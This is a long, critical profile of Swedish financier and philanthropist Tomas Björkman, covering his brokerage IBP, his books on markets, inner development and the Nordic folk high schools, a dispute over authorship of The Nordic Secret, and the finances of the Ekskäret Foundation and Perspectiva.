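# Tomas Björkman: from Swedish investment banking to the Ekskäret Foundation, Perspectiva and the Inner Development Goals

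## From physics to investment banking, and why he left

Tomas Björkman (born 3 March 1958 in Borås, western Sweden) is a Swedish financier who became a philanthropist and author. He founded a brokerage, IBP Fondkommission, in 1990, and it passed to the Swiss private banking group EFG in 2001. Since leaving business, he has founded or co-founded about ten organisations, including the Ekskäret Foundation in Stockholm and the research institute Perspectiva in London. He also chairs the foundation behind the Inner Development Goals, a list of human skills and qualities that its makers believe people need for the world to reach the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. He has written or co-written three books.

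All of this rests on Björkman's belief that societies can manage deep change only if many of their members develop psychologically, becoming more self-aware, more empathetic and better at handling complexity. He calls this inner development, and on his website he describes wide access to it as a "prerequisite for stable and flourishing democracies". This is an unexpected view for a financier, and his route to it has become part of his appeal. In a statement of December 2024 he counts his "converted banker" story among the reasons why podcasts and conferences invited him, so the story is worth checking.

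### Physics, then business

Björkman grew up on a small family farm outside Borås and studied natural sciences at Bäckängskolan, a school in the town. He took a bachelor's degree in physics at Uppsala University and a master's at the University of Sussex in England. He describes his subjects as mathematics and theoretical physics. McGranaghan adds in *Tomas Björkman*, the introduction to a 2021 podcast interview, that Björkman took macroeconomics on the side.

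In his twenties, Björkman chose commerce over an academic career. He explains that he would "gladly have dedicated" his life to science but wanted to change the world as well as understand it. In that explanation, he does not say what change he had in mind at the time or why he thought business was the way to bring it about.

Björkman says his business career lasted twenty-five years, in a book foreword that appears in the Ekskäret Foundation's *Our Founder Tomas Björkman*. If it ended in 2006, the year usually given for his exit from finance, it began around 1981, nine years before he founded IBP. He worked in information technology and property development as well as investment banking. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with humanity's future that he joined in 2014, also mentions media. His website has no company names or results for the IT and property ventures, so it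 is hard to tell how much of his fortune came from them.

IBP stands for Investment Banking Partners, and *fondkommission* is a Swedish word for securities brokerage. By 1996 the firm had offices in Stockholm, Gothenburg, Malmö, Oslo and Helsinki. That year Björkman moved to Geneva to start a similar business.

### What a structured product is, and whether IBP sold them first

IBP was the first company to bring structured financial instruments to Scandinavia, according to the biographical pages of Björkman's 2016 book, *The Market Myth*.

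A structured product combines an ordinary investment with a bet on a market. Suppose interest rates are 5 percent and a saver invests 100 kronor for five years. The seller can put about 78 kronor into a bond, which will grow to 100 (78.35 × 1.05⁵ ≈ 100), and spend the other 22 on an option on a share index, a contract that pays out if the index rises and pays nothing if it falls. If 22 kronor buys an option on 100 kronor's worth of shares, a 40 percent rise in the index gives the saver 140 kronor at the end. If the index falls, the saver still gets 100 back.

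The same 100 kronor left in the plain bond would have grown to about 128, so a saver who gets back only the original 100 has given up about 28 kronor of interest. The index has to rise by about 28 percent over the five years before the package beats the bond, and fees make the comparison worse. The terms also depend heavily on interest rates. At 10 percent the bond costs 62 kronor and leaves 38 for the option, while at 2 percent it costs 91 and leaves 9.

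Real products were harder to understand than this. *Indexobligationer* (2005), a review by the Swedish financial regulator Finansinspektionen, describes an index-linked bond that a Swedish issuer sold in autumn 2004. The saver paid a 10 percent premium over the face value plus a 2 percent commission. The issuer promised to repay the face value after about 54 months, plus 1.28 times any rise in the Stockholm share index, using an average of the index over the last four months. If the index did not rise, the saver lost about a tenth of the money. The regulator calculated that the same bond would have earned 28 percent a year if issued in June 1996 and lost 2 percent a year if issued in December 1998.

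Finansinspektionen also explains why a buyer could do badly even in a good market. The issuer or the distributor usually set the price, so a saver had no assurance that professional investors would have paid as much. Someone who needed the money early could find few buyers. If the issuer failed, deposit insurance did not cover the loan. The regulator concluded that the written information given to savers generally fell short of the rules, partly because sellers showed total returns over the whole term, before commission. Its review covered material from four large banks (Föreningssparbanken, Handelsbanken, Nordea and SEB) and is not evidence about how Björkman's firm treated its customers. Finansinspektionen later published a study titled *Stora risker och lägre avkastning med strukturerade investeringsprodukter* ("Large risks and lower returns with structured investment products").

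IBP could have been the first to introduce these products in Sweden. Nowakowska's *Swedbank keeps it simple* dates that bank's first index-linked bonds in Sweden to 1991, a year after Björkman founded his firm, which narrowly allows the claim but doesn't confirm it. "Introduce" could also mean distributing the bonds rather than issuing them. Finansinspektionen describes a Swedish market in which banks and other financial companies issued the bonds, while securities firms distributed those of foreign banks to the public. A brokerage like IBP would probably have been a distributor, and it could have brought a foreign product to Sweden before any Swedish bank issued its own. For now, Björkman's own account is the only evidence that IBP was first, or that it sold such products at all.

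### The sale to EFG

The sale is better documented. EFG International's *Rapport annuel 2005* lists IBP Fondkommission among the group's acquisitions, under 2001, as the first outside Switzerland. The list has a separate entry for a "Structured Notes Business" in Scandinavia and Europe, but does not connect it to IBP. The Swedish business magazine *Affärsvärlden* covered IBP's sale under a headline about a big deal for Sweden's most secretive finance "lads". The plural "lads" and the word "Partners" in the firm's name suggest that Björkman did not own the firm alone, although in the foreword he writes of selling "my company".

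He also writes there that the buyer, EFG, was one of Switzerland's larger banks, which overstates its size in 2001. EFG had started its private bank only in 1995, and by EFG International's own figures it had 182 employees and managed 5.3 billion Swiss francs at the end of 2000. Five years later it had 1,053 employees and managed 47.3 billion francs. The description better suits the bank EFG became, or perhaps the larger group that owned it.

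Neither party's description of the deal gives a price. EFG's 2005 accounts offer one weak clue, a breakdown of the group's goodwill, which is the amount it had paid for businesses above the value of their net assets. IBP is not listed separately, so any remaining goodwill from its purchase is presumably included in the residual line of 17.6 million francs. That figure excludes the net assets themselves and the part of its older goodwill that EFG had already written off, so it suggests only very loosely that the price was in the tens of millions of francs rather than the hundreds.

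After the sale, Björkman chaired the EFG Investment Bank in Stockholm, which grew out of the brokerage. EFG International's growth chart lists the Swedish bank separately from the purchase of IBP, so he may have become chairman under that name somewhat later than 2001. EFG International renamed the bank EFG Bank AB in February 2009 (EFG International, 2009).

He also sat on the board of the Swiss parent. In April 2005 he and three other directors chose not to renew their terms, as the group's chairman, Jean Pierre Cuoni, told shareholders in the annual report. EFG floated on the Swiss stock exchange six months later and raised 1.39 billion francs. Biographies put Björkman's final exit from finance in 2006, which is consistent with his leaving in stages. He set up the Ekskäret Foundation in 2008. In a statement of December 2024, he said he had left the corporate world "fifteen years ago",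 which would be 2009, but that is probably a round number.

### His reasons

By his own account, Björkman left investment banking mostly because he was drawn to ideas. In the foreword that the Ekskäret Foundation reprints, he writes that "the call of the world of ideas was irresistible". He had trained as a theorist and wanted to look for connections between fields such as neuroscience, developmental psychology and sociology.

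Björkman also writes that business was "an exhilarating journey" that changed how he saw the world, chiefly by making him more aware of what was driving him and of which motives he wanted to guide the second half of his life. He expresses no regret and says he is proud of what he achieved in business, so the phrase "converted banker" misleads if it suggests that he came to think banking was wrong. His later criticism of market thinking is aimed at economic ideas, and he does not present it as a confession.

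The reason that matters most for what Björkman did next came from his work in banking. In *Leading from the Edge of the Unknown*, an interview at the co-working space he had helped to found in Berlin, the anthropologist Joana Breidenbach reports that he saw that the "inner quality" of managers was a key factor in success. By this he means capacities such as self-reflection and the ability to look at a matter from several perspectives. This is one man's impression, though many people who have worked under different bosses would share it. It is easy to see depth in a manager whose results are already known to be good, and Björkman offers no comparison with reflective managers who failed or unreflective ones who succeeded.

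Björkman gave all of these reasons himself, in writing or in interviews, after the fact. The outside record is compatible with them, but also with more ordinary ones. Breidenbach notes that he had made a lot of money. Four directors left EFG's board together in a year when the group was shrinking the board and preparing to go public, so the timing of his departure from it may have had little to do with philosophy.

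### Kegan and the girl at the camp

Björkman found a theory for his observation in adult developmental psychology, the study of how people's ways of making sense of the world can keep changing in adulthood. He relies most on Robert Kegan, a developmental psychologist at Harvard. Björkman doesn't say when he first read Kegan, but by 2015 he knew the field well enough to introduce it to Lene Rachel Andersen, the co-author of his second book.

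Kegan describes five stages of development, from early childhood to a form of mind that few adults reach. The stages differ in what a person can step back from and examine, which he calls "object", and what the person is too embedded in to see, which he calls "subject". People develop by moving things from subject to object. Most of the interest in adults concerns the move from a socialised mind to a self-authoring one. A person with a socialised mind takes their values and sense of worth from the people and groups around them. A person with a self-authoring mind still listens to those people, but judges what they say by values they have examined and made their own. If a boss calls a piece of work poor, an employee with a socialised mind experiences the criticism as a verdict on themselves, while one with a self-authoring mind can judge the work by their own standard and may decide that the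 criticism is fair.

The step has no direct connection with intelligence or goodness. The values that a self-authoring person has worked out may be bad ones.

Björkman likes to explain the idea with a conversation he overheard at a youth camp on Ekskäret, the island in the Stockholm archipelago that his foundation owns. As he told Breidenbach, a girl complained to a camp leader about the stress of fitting in everything she wanted to do: social media, sports, friends. After the leader asked her some probing questions, she said, "I don't have to do all the things I want to do!" In Björkman's reading, her will "had" her until that moment, when she came to own it.

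It illustrates moving something from subject to object well, but it is a weaker example of the step from the socialised to the self-authoring mind, which Breidenbach's article discusses next. In Kegan's scheme, being run by one's own wants belongs to an earlier stage, and learning to hold them at a distance is part of how a teenager reaches the socialised mind. The girl's wants may really have been other people's expectations, which is plausible with social media and friends. Even so, a stage is supposed to be a general way of making meaning that takes years to change, and a single remark at a summer camp can't show that anyone has changed stage.

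Research supports part of Kegan's picture. Psychologists measure the stages with a long interview, in which trained raters score how people reason about experiences such as anger, success or feeling torn, rather than the opinions they hold. Raters score the interviews fairly consistently, and adults do differ in the way Kegan describes. In *In Over Our Heads* (1994) he reported that more than half of the adults studied had not fully reached the self-authoring stage, but the samples were small and skewed towards educated Americans. The interview is slow and expensive, so few researchers have followed the same people for the many years needed to show that individuals move through the stages in a fixed order. Some studies have found that leaders who score higher get better ratings from colleagues. This is consistent with what Björkman says he saw in banking, but such correlations can't show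 that the higher stage caused the better leadership. The evidence is weakest for the claim that Björkman's later work depends on, which is that a camp, course or retreat can move large numbers of people from one stage to the next.

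## The argument of his books, and what he says about technology

Björkman's three books explain why he thinks the inner development of individuals matters to a whole society. In *The Market Myth* (2016), he argues that people made the market and can remake it. In *The World We Create* (2017 in Swedish, 2019 in English), he extends the argument to most of social life and adds that the remaking will require more complex minds than most people now have. *The Nordic Secret* (2017), credited to him and the Danish writer Lene Rachel Andersen, argues from history that Scandinavia once changed its fortunes by developing enough of its people. Fri Tanke, which he co-founded, is the Swedish publisher of all three.

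### The rules that make a market

Björkman's book *The Market Myth* rests on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between constitutive and regulating rules. The rules for moving chess pieces are constitutive, because without them there is no chess, while a time limit only regulates a game that already exists. His journal article of the same title counts property rights and the legal status of companies as constitutive rules, and price controls as regulating ones. Even if a government abolished every price control, the law would still have to settle what people can own, for how long, and whether a company can own things as a person does. Different answers produce different markets, all of which could be called "free".

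He extends Adam Smith's metaphor by giving the market two invisible hands, one that bakes the cake and one that cuts it. The constitutive rules affect both. His main example is copyright. Without it, people have less reason to create, but if it lasts very long, owners collect money for decades while others can't build on the work. He estimates that about ten years would be the best compromise.

Björkman defended short copyright terms in late 2022 on The Great Simplification, a podcast by the American energy analyst Nate Hagens. He said that a company deciding whether to invest discounts anything beyond twenty years "to absolutely zero". That overstates the effect. If a work earns the same royalty every year and the company discounts future income at 10 percent a year, the first ten years account for about 61 percent of the work's present value and the first twenty for 85 percent. A ten-year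 limit would therefore remove nearly two-fifths of the reward. But years 51 to 75 are worth less than 1 percent, so extending an already long copyright gives creators almost no extra incentive. Many economists agree with him on this point, and seventeen of them made the argument to the US Supreme Court in 2002, when it was considering a twenty-year extension. Most works also earn most of their money early, which helps the case for a short term, and the economist Rufus Pollock has estimated the best length at about fifteen years.

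Some of his supporting facts are less reliable. He told Hagens that Disney had lobbied to keep Mickey Mouse out of the public domain and that there was talk of extending copyright to 150 years. Congress lengthened the term twice, to 75 and then 95 years, but did not extend it again, and the first Mickey Mouse films entered the public domain in January 2024. He also said that 85 percent of all exchange on the global market is in immaterial property rights. Goods make up roughly three-quarters of world trade, so he may have been thinking of a different statistic, the share of intangible assets in the value of large American companies.

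He would also measure companies' results by more than profit, widen the duties of shareholders and directors, limit companies' claim to the rights of persons, and give employees a say in decisions. Shareholders who commit to keeping their shares for ten years might get ten times the votes.

No economist seems to have published a reply to the book. An economist would probably object that people can choose a market's rules but not the effects, because everyone in the market adapts. For example, under the voting proposal, a founder who commits to keeping 20 percent of the shares while newer investors hold the rest on ordinary terms would have 200 of every 280 votes, or 71 percent. That might let the founder plan for the long term, but it might also let a bad founder stay in control for decades, and it fits poorly with the proposal to make companies more democratic. Björkman accepts that regulating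 rules usually reduce efficiency somewhat, but he told Hagens that constitutive rules can change "without losing efficiency". Two minutes later he made the more defensible claim that the changed market would produce a lot, though "Perhaps not as much as today".

It is also less clear than Björkman suggests that anyone important holds the opposite view. He traces the modern myth to a meeting that the economist Friedrich Hayek called at Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland in 1947, and accuses its heirs of treating markets as natural phenomena. But Hayek's own paper at that meeting argued that a competitive market depends on its legal framework, and that the law on patents, copyright and corporations might need drastic reform. Milton Friedman, another participant, was one of the seventeen economists who opposed the longer copyright. Björkman disagrees with these men about what the rules should achieve,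 but they agree with him that people make the rules.

### God, Science and the Market

If people can rewrite the rules of the market, they need a standard for judging the new ones, and Björkman doesn't think the market can supply it. A society can use prices to allocate private goods efficiently, but not to work out what it owes to future generations. In *The Market Myth*, an essay drawn from the book, Björkman (2020) calls the market "very thin" as an ultimate authority, meaning what people appeal to when they have run out of other reasons. People appeal to it, for example, to explain why an investment banker earns so much more than a professor.

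*The World We Create* traces the history of this. In the introduction, excerpted by the British political platform The Alternative UK (A/UK) in *How do we balance our needs today with the needs of future generations?*, Björkman writes that humanity has passed through four "thought perspectives", or ways of experiencing and interpreting the world, the latest being postmodernism. He seems to mean the tribal, pre-modern, modern and postmodern worldviews, the sequence he gives in a conversation with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, Voices with Vervaeke's *Understanding the meta crisis and metamodernism w/ Tomas Bjorkman*. In his account, the authority was God in the pre-modern world and Science in the modern one. Postmodern thinkers then showed how far both depend on human stories but put nothing in their place, so the Market became the authority by default.

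Björkman wants a new metanarrative, an overarching story by which a society justifies its rules and values, but everyone would know that people had made this one up. He acknowledges that a single story for the whole world could become a subtle form of colonialism, so he says it should be a story about a good process, a framework in which many cultures can live together and keep arguing.

Björkman concedes a lot with this answer. Liberal political philosophers such as John Rawls already proposed something close to a framework of fair procedures that people with different beliefs can all accept, and such a framework may not need a common story to support it. It is also doubtful that a story can work as an ultimate authority when everyone regards it as provisional. The Market's takeover also looks far from complete. About three-quarters of the world's people still identified with a religion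 in 2020, and in Björkman's own country, Sweden, the government spends about half of national income for reasons that have little to do with market prices. He is probably describing how policymakers began to talk after 1989 more than what most people believe.

### Money and oxygen

Björkman's account of history rests on a theory of what kinds of things exist. Björkman (2020), in *How Deep Is The Shift We Are Facing?*, an edited interview with the journalist David Fuller, says that people live in three worlds at once: the natural world of oxygen and gravity, the inner world of dreams, values and meaning, and the socially constructed world, which he calls the collective imaginary after the Canadian sociologist Gérard Bouchard. The collective imaginary, which most people hardly notice, consists of shared agreements and stories, such as money, property and nations, that exist because people act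 as if they do.

Björkman's favourite illustration compares money with oxygen. A person in a modern society who lacks either one will die. But if all of humanity decided to stop depending on money, it "could be gone tomorrow", whereas no such decision could end the dependence on oxygen. He thinks that in politics people get this backwards, treating the limits of the planet as negotiable and market forces as laws of nature.

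The contrast is a good one, and he uses it best in his point about the planet. But "tomorrow" is misleading because, as he tells Hagens, a society without money would need some other way to allocate goods, and finding one is most of the difficulty. Prisoners of war in German camps in the Second World War had little usable money and soon began quoting prices in cigarettes. People invented money, but a large society needs something like it whether or not its members agree that it does.

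He also stretches the category to include mathematics, which he told Fuller exists only by collective agreement, like marriages and presidents. Yet when Hagens cited the energy in a barrel of oil as a plain truth, Björkman replied that the units are human inventions but the energy they measure is real. He could say the same of mathematics, since people chose the symbol 7 but cannot make the number divisible by two by agreeing that it is.

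### Minds as complex as the world

Björkman then returns to developmental psychology. He argues that the world is growing more complex, so, in the words of his introduction, "our inner complexity needs to match the outer complexity of our world". He told Fuller that a small elite isn't enough, and that a large part of the population has to be able to "hold" the change. On Hagens's podcast he applied the argument to companies, which he said are pushing responsibility down from managers to ordinary teams. He said many employees thrive on this, but in some organisations up to half can't cope, and some burn out. He gave no source for the figure.

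Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a similar principle from 1950s cybernetics (the study of control systems), holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to deal with. But the controller can be an organisation. Thousands of specialists with ordinary minds build airliners, though no single person understands how to build one. In the same way, prices let a buyer respond to a copper shortage without knowing that a mine has closed, which was Hayek's best argument for them. Björkman does say that institutions must grow more complex too, so the disagreement is over how far they can make up for the limits of individual minds. His view looks strongest for democracy, since voters have to judge problems that they can't entirely hand over to specialists.

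He adds urgency with a term from physics. In the foreword that the Ekskäret Foundation reprints, he writes that civilisation has reached a bifurcation point, from which it will either move on to a more complex form of organisation or collapse. In mathematics, a bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions alters what states a system can settle into. A simple case is the equation

dx/dt = rx − x³

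When r is below zero, x always settles at 0. When r rises above zero, 0 becomes unstable and x moves to either √r or −√r, and a tiny push determines which. A ruler pressed from both ends behaves similarly when it suddenly buckles left or right.

But neither branch is more advanced than the other. Some chemical systems jump to more ordered patterns when driven hard, which is nearer to what Björkman has in mind, but nobody has an equation showing that civilisation is near such a point or that only two paths lead away from it. "Breakthrough or breakdown" is his judgement about history, and physics provides no evidence for it. He told Hagens that small policy changes "will not cut it". But countries repaired much of the damage to the ozone layer with a treaty on particular chemicals, without needing to change their worldview. Climate change is harder, but not obviously a different kind of problem.

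### Metamodernism

These views place Björkman among the metamodernists. Metamodernism is a loose family of ideas for keeping postmodern criticism while building shared stories again. The word came into common use among critics of art and culture around 2010, and later writers gave it a political and psychological meaning, the one that interests him. Björkman calls it "a placeholder" for whatever worldview comes after the postmodern one. He told Hagens that a metamodern thinker accepts that no perspective holds the whole truth, uses several of them together, and still insists that there is a reality people must answer to.

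Björkman's ranking of worldviews is more controversial than the idea of looking at a problem from several sides, which few people would object to. His sequence runs from tribal societies to people who think roughly as he does. He told Hagens that someone with a metamodern worldview might see and even predict things that others can't, but he offered no predictions that would let anyone check. He is aware of the postmodern objection that talk of progress is only one group imposing its perspective on others, and he answers that without some idea of progress, society has no direction. This explains why he wants such an idea but doesn't show that his ordering of worldviews is right. He guesses that 1 or 2 percent of Swedes would find the metamodern outlook congenial.

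### The folk high schools

*The Nordic Secret* matters to Björkman's argument because it describes a society that large-scale inner development might have changed. Its subject is Bildung, a German idea of education as the moral, emotional and cultural formation of the whole person. Schiller, Goethe, Herder and Humboldt developed the idea around 1800, and the Danish pastor N. F. S. Grundtvig wanted to give ordinary people something like it. This led to the folk high school, a boarding school where young adults, many from farming families, spent some months studying history, literature, song and practical subjects, usually without exams. The first opened at Rødding in 1844.

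Björkman says that far-sighted Nordic intellectuals and politicians saw industrialisation coming, feared that frightened people would turn to authoritarian leaders, and built what he calls "retreat centres" to prevent this. He believes these schools helped their students move from what Kegan calls a socialised mind to a self-authoring one. He says that by 1900 there were 100 in Denmark, 75 in Norway and 150 in Sweden, and that at the movement's height, about a century ago, up to 10 percent of each generation could attend.

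The Swedish figure is almost certainly wrong. Sweden opened its first folk high schools in 1868 and had only around thirty by 1900. It has about 150 today, so Björkman has probably used the modern number by mistake, and his Norwegian figure also looks closer to the present one. The Danish number is rather high but of the right order of magnitude.

This affects the 10 percent as well. Denmark had about 2.4 million people in 1900, with roughly 43,000 of any one age. If a tenth of them attended 100 schools, each school would have had 43 students a year, which is quite possible. In Sweden, a tenth of an age group would have been about 9,000 people. Thirty schools would have needed 300 students each, far too many for small rural boarding schools. Björkman's "critical mass" may have existed in Denmark, but it is hard to see how Sweden could have had one by 1900.

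He also exaggerates how badly the Nordic countries started out, describing all of them as undemocratic and among Europe's poorest at the end of the 1800s. It is fair to call Finland and much of Sweden poor. But Denmark, where the folk high school movement began and was strongest, had an income per person around the western European average by 1870. Its 1849 constitution gave a large share of adult men the vote when only a few of the schools existed.

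The schools could still have caused much of what followed. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where many leaders of the farming cooperatives, and of the farmers' party that pressed for parliamentary government, had attended one. But farmers who were already organised and fairly prosperous were also the most likely to found schools and send their children to them, so the influence could run either way. Other causes were at work too. Denmark had made schooling compulsory in 1814 and Sweden in 1842, most Scandinavians could read, many farmers owned their land, Britain bought Danish butter and bacon, and strong labour movements fought for the vote and for welfare. Sweden grew rich with far fewer of these schools per person than Denmark, and Switzerland and the Netherlands became stable, wealthy democracies without a comparable movement.

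Germany is a harder case for the theory, because it invented Bildung and still fell to Hitler. A defender can reply that German Bildung mostly stayed with the educated middle class, while the Nordic schools took it to farmers and workers. That is reasonable, but if mass access is what mattered, Sweden's low numbers become a bigger problem. The first edition of the book has a chapter on "control cases" and another titled "Does our thinking hold up?", so Björkman and his co-author took such objections seriously. A better test would compare similar Danish districts that got a school early or late, to see whether cooperatives and political participation grew faster in the early ones. Even this wouldn't show that the students had changed stage in Kegan's sense, since nobody measured their stages and the theory came a century later.

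Björkman's American example suggests what a school of this kind can do. The educator Myles Horton visited Denmark and then helped to found the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee. Rosa Parks attended a workshop there in the summer of 1955, a few months before she refused to give up her seat on a Montgomery bus, and she later spoke warmly of what it had given her. But she had already been active in the civil rights movement for over a decade. Highlander probably gave a committed person confidence and allies, which is valuable but a smaller change than making an obedient person independent.

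Björkman's claims vary in strength. He told Fuller that the Nordic story is a "case study", not a blueprint, and that the region succeeded for many reasons. A moment later he said the idea had been tested on a large scale in three countries, "And it worked!" The evidence supports his more cautious claim for Denmark, where the schools were probably one useful cause among several.

### Who wrote The Nordic Secret

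Andersen and Björkman now disagree about who wrote *The Nordic Secret*. In *Statement by Lene Rachel Andersen about The Nordic Secret*, dated 20 December, Andersen (2024) says that she wrote the book between 2015 and 2017, and that Björkman, the editor of the first edition, has since promoted it as his own with her as co-author. Björkman replied a week later that they were co-authors. By his account, she brought the knowledge of Bildung and he brought adult developmental psychology. He paid for a year of her work and arranged publication, and she received all the revenue.

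The two statements agree more than their tone suggests. Björkman says that Andersen did extensive further research and wrote the first draft of every chapter, which the two then revised together. In 2022, before this exchange, he told Hagens that she "really did the most heavy work". On his website he calls her the main author.

The first edition of *The Nordic Secret*, published in November 2017, doesn't support calling Björkman an "editor". Its title page names both Andersen and Björkman, with her name first. Both signed the preface, which uses "we" throughout when describing the research and writing, and in which he thanks her for "the bulk of the hard work". The second edition, published in January 2024, lists her alone, as Nordic Bildung's *Book Info* shows, and Björkman says he agreed to this when she asked him in 2023. He was formally a co-author of the first edition, and both say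 she wrote the drafts. Only the two of them can know how much of the thinking was his, and they no longer agree.

### What he says about technology

Björkman treats technology mainly as a reason the old worldview no longer works. The preface to *The Nordic Secret* describes a move from industrial nation states to "a digital global economy", as large as the earlier move from farming to industry. He told Vervaeke that the rationalist worldview of the Enlightenment had given humanity medicine, democracy and human rights, but had now reached its limits. Because rapid technical change also makes the future harder to foresee, he concludes that societies should stop designing utopias and focus on good ways of making decisions.

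He therefore wants a lot of experimentation. In the interview with Fuller he mentions new ways of living and working together, cryptocurrencies and "blockchain democracy", but doesn't say what would count as success. He also wants people to try new "psycho-technologies", a term he takes from Vervaeke for practices that train attention and thinking. He believes software can help spread these cheaply, and his foundation has backed 29k, an app for this purpose. But he told Fuller that deep personal change still takes "immersive, real-life experience".

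Björkman is most definite about social media. When Hagens asked what he would do as a benevolent dictator, he said he would take control of the platforms' algorithms and adjust them to serve shared understanding and empathy instead of profit. He called this a small tweak that could have "a tremendous impact in just a couple of years". Experiments so far suggest a smaller effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no measurable change in political polarisation. In a later experiment on X, researchers moved hostile partisan posts down users' feeds, and the users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a hundred-point scale. Neither experiment tested his actual proposal, which is to change the feed for a whole society over several years, so he could still be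 right about the long run.

Björkman appears to have said almost nothing in public about artificial intelligence. The subject doesn't come up in his long conversation with Hagens, which took place around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he seems to have made no substantial statement about it in 2025 or 2026.

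## The organisations he founded and paid for

Björkman's philanthropy is based on the idea that people develop when they meet others in the right surroundings. He provides a place and some of the money, brings people together, and then leaves them to run the project. On his website, he describes his distinctive contribution as uniting "change-makers" and says his initiatives "have their own autonomy and have to speak for themselves".

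Björkman lets chance guide what he supports. At Esalen, a retreat centre in California, he met Steffen Stäuber, a young German who had just sold his communications company and was travelling while he decided what to do next. They talked for fifteen minutes, and Björkman told him to call when he got home so that they could create a space together. Breidenbach reports that a few months later they founded the CoCreation Loft in Berlin, a rooftop flat with about a dozen desks and a meditation room. A grants committee would have taken much longer to decide, but it would also have asked what the loft was meant to achieve.

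### Ekskäret

Björkman set up the Ekskäret Foundation with others in 2008. Its island retreat took its first guests in 2011 and offers courses in personal development and invitation-only conferences called "Learning Labs". Teenagers come for camps run by Protus, a youth organisation that the foundation started to offer an alternative to the camps where young Swedes prepare for confirmation in the Lutheran church. The Protus camps have no religious or ideological affiliation. Björkman dates them to 2008, while other accounts give 2010. Both dates are before the island opened to guests, so the first camps were probably held elsewhere.

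In 2016 the foundation opened Ekskäret Klustret, a co-working space in central Stockholm for people who want to change society. The subsidiary that runs it, Ekskäret Gemenskap, publishes accounts, which give a rare view of what such a meeting place costs. Sales fell from 2.8 million kronor in 2019 to 1.0 million in 2022, when the company lost 629,000 kronor and the foundation put in 600,000 to cover the loss. Ekskäret Gemenskap (2023) blames the pandemic, which is reasonable, although the company had already lost 310,000 kronor in 2019. It must also have received more than 840,000 kronor of new capital in 2021, presumably from the foundation, because its equity went from negative to positive that year despite a large loss.

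The company left its premises in mid-2022, ran its activities online that autumn and moved to smaller premises in January 2023. It has almost no staff costs because its members manage the space themselves, under directives from the foundation. Since the move it has nearly broken even, losing 10,000 kronor in 2023 and 34,000 in 2024. But the foundation no longer wants to own subsidiaries, and the company expected to need a new owner during 2025 (Ekskäret Gemenskap, 2025). Over six years the space lost about 2.6 million kronor, which is not much for a rich man's foundation but enough to show that Björkman's autonomy has usually come with financial support.

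Björkman's website lists "Lakefront - Emerge Stockholm Campus" as a new project, which may become the next meeting place. The listing gives no details beyond "More information soon". He has also started K9, a property venture that combines shared housing with shared offices.

### Perspectiva

Perspectiva, the London research institute, came out of conversations between Björkman and Jonathan Rowson, a Scottish philosopher and chess grandmaster, in the second half of 2015. Rowson had spent six years running the Social Brain Centre at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a British charity that researches social questions, where he wrote reports on behaviour change and climate change. He had just published *Spiritualise*, which argued that public life should take spirituality seriously. He brought experience of turning psychology into policy research, and an audience for that work.

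Björkman had noticed at his retreats that people who worked on social change talked about reason and evidence in formal meetings, but in small groups they talked about longing, purpose and how they might change themselves. Both men admired the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, and wondered why its ideas had so little effect on policy. According to Perspectiva, they began to suspect that such organisations avoided questions of meaning for fear of not looking serious. A simpler possible explanation is that the governments of the day disagreed with the think tank's economics.

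The charity's full name is Perspectives on Systems, Souls and Society. In Perspectiva's *Trustees' report and financial statements* (2021), Rowson explains "systems" as the exterior world of processes and events, "souls" as the interior world of thoughts and feelings, and "society" as the shared world of norms and narratives. These are close to Björkman's three worlds. The claim is that a change in one tends to fail unless the others change too. In 2018, for example, France planned to raise its fuel tax. This was a sensible way to change a system, but many drivers felt humiliated by it, the yellow vest protesters turned that feeling into a story about a contemptuous elite, and the government backed down.

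A political scientist could explain the yellow vest protests without mentioning souls, but Perspectiva stresses them because few other secular charities do. It uses "soul" for everything broadly spiritual. It also warns that "spiritual retreats cannot by themselves rebuild broken political economies". That caution is useful for Perspectiva itself, because its co-founder Björkman owns a retreat through his foundation.

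Perspectiva is best known for its publishing. Its press had published eight titles by the end of 2024, including Björkman's *The World We Create* and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist's *The Matter with Things*. McGilchrist came to Perspectiva after Penguin's Allen Lane imprint asked him to shorten his book. Perspectiva also curates the Realisation Festival, a three-day summer event at a country house in Dorset, and runs Emerge, a website and network for people who connect social change with the inner life. The Ekskäret Foundation, the Berlin loft and Perspectiva started Emerge together in 2018, and Perspectiva took control of it in 2020.

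Its most original project is the Antidebate, a group exercise on a provocative question such as whether war is natural. An online survey beforehand identifies the themes that divide people. Participants then stand along a line according to how far they agree with a statement on each theme, and a facilitator asks some of them why. After a break, anyone can take a stand on a point they care about, and others walk over to join them. The facilitators then ask those who have dropped out what the rest are missing. At the end everyone lines up again on the original question, and the facilitators ask people why they have moved or stayed. The aim is to understand the disagreement better, and participants don't have to reach a consensus.

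Björkman was an important early donor to Perspectiva but not its largest. The figures below come from Perspectiva's annual accounts, including its *Trustees' report and financial statements* (2020) and *Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2024). The Fetzer Institute is an American foundation that supports spiritual work.

| Year | Income | Spending | Grants from Björkman | Grants from Fetzer |
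|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £322,572 | £236,864 | £62,801 | £152,763 |
| 2020 | £375,319 | £325,625 | £86,244 | £287,429 |
| 2021 | £264,982 | £342,919 | none | £51,551 |
| 2022 | £487,661 | £200,800 | none listed | £335,740 |
| 2023 | £263,803 | £410,874 | none listed | £80,535 |
| 2024 | £295,599 | £415,991 | none listed | none |

Björkman gave about a fifth of Perspectiva's income in 2019 and 2020. (A note in the 2020 accounts puts his 2019 grant at £52,801, but only the higher figure fits the total.) Over the six years Fetzer gave £908,000, about six times Björkman's £149,000. The charity has therefore outgrown its founder's funding while depending heavily on Fetzer's.

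That dependence caused trouble. In July 2022 Fetzer unexpectedly sent £335,739 as a bridging grant because it was changing strategy and might not fund Perspectiva again. The charity used the money to expand to a team of seven, hoping that memberships, consultancy and books would replace donations. They didn't bring in enough, and two years of deficits cut its reserves from £450,000 to £183,000. The trustees expect that from 2026 a smaller team and new books, six of them supported by the Open Society Foundations, will end the deficits.

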